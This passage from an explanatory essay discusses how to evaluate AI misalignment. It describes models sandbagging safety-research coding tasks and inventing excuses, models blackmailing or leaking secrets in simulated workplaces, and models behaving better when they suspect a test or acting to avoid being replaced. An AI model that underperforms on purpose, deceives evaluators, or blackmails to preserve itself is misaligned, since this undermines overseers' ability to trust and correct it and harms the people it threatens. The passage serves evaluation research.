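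A model that kept quiet would be harder to catch. Suppose a model completes 20% of coding tasks presented as safety research and 30% of matched tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. Someone who saw only the safety tasks might conclude that the model couldn't do them or thought its solutions wouldn't work. The matched tasks make both explanations less likely, because the work is similar and only the stated purpose differs. If the model has ethical doubts about safety research, its poor work may reflect what it wants rather than what it believes about the code. If it also invents excuses, its words and actions will seem consistent on the safety tasks alone.

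### Does it matter whether a model thinks the situation is real?

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, put models in simulated workplaces where they could blackmail people or leak secrets. Models acted harmfully more often when they wrote that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was probably a test. This difference alone does not show that believing the situation was real caused the harm.

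The same pattern could arise even if that belief had no effect. Suppose a model happens to reason carefully in half of its runs and carelessly in the other half.

| Reasoning | Says it is a test | Says it is real | Chance of blackmail, whatever it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Careless | 20% | 80% | 60% |

In this invented example, the model blackmails someone in 50% of the runs in which it says the situation is real and in 20% of those in which it says it is a test. The gap arises because, when the model reasons carefully, it is more likely both to notice the signs of a test and to find reasons not to blackmail anyone. Among runs with equally careful reasoning, the blackmail rate is the same whether the model says the situation is real or a test.

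The choice could also influence the stated belief. A model already inclined to refuse may mention that the scenario looks artificial as one more reason, just as students in a laboratory game might choose first and then report a belief that justifies the choice. A model may also notice a test without writing anything about it. Blandfort and Pawar warn that some leading models may have behaved near-perfectly in their workplace tests because they recognised the tests.

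An experimenter could learn more by randomly choosing which runs get the belief. Sutradhar and Roger tried this on a small scale by placing claims about the model's situation between their special markers in some of Anthropic's scenarios. This didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt, partly because the small models they used often acted as if they believed ordinary prompts too. They don't claim that the models believed the statements, since a model that was only going along with the statements would behave the same way.

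Even a successful experiment would leave the model's goals uncertain. A model that wants to pass safety tests would behave well when it thinks it is being tested. A model that wants to avoid being replaced would have no reason to blackmail anyone if it thought the threat to replace it was fictional. Both would do more harm when they believed the situation was real.
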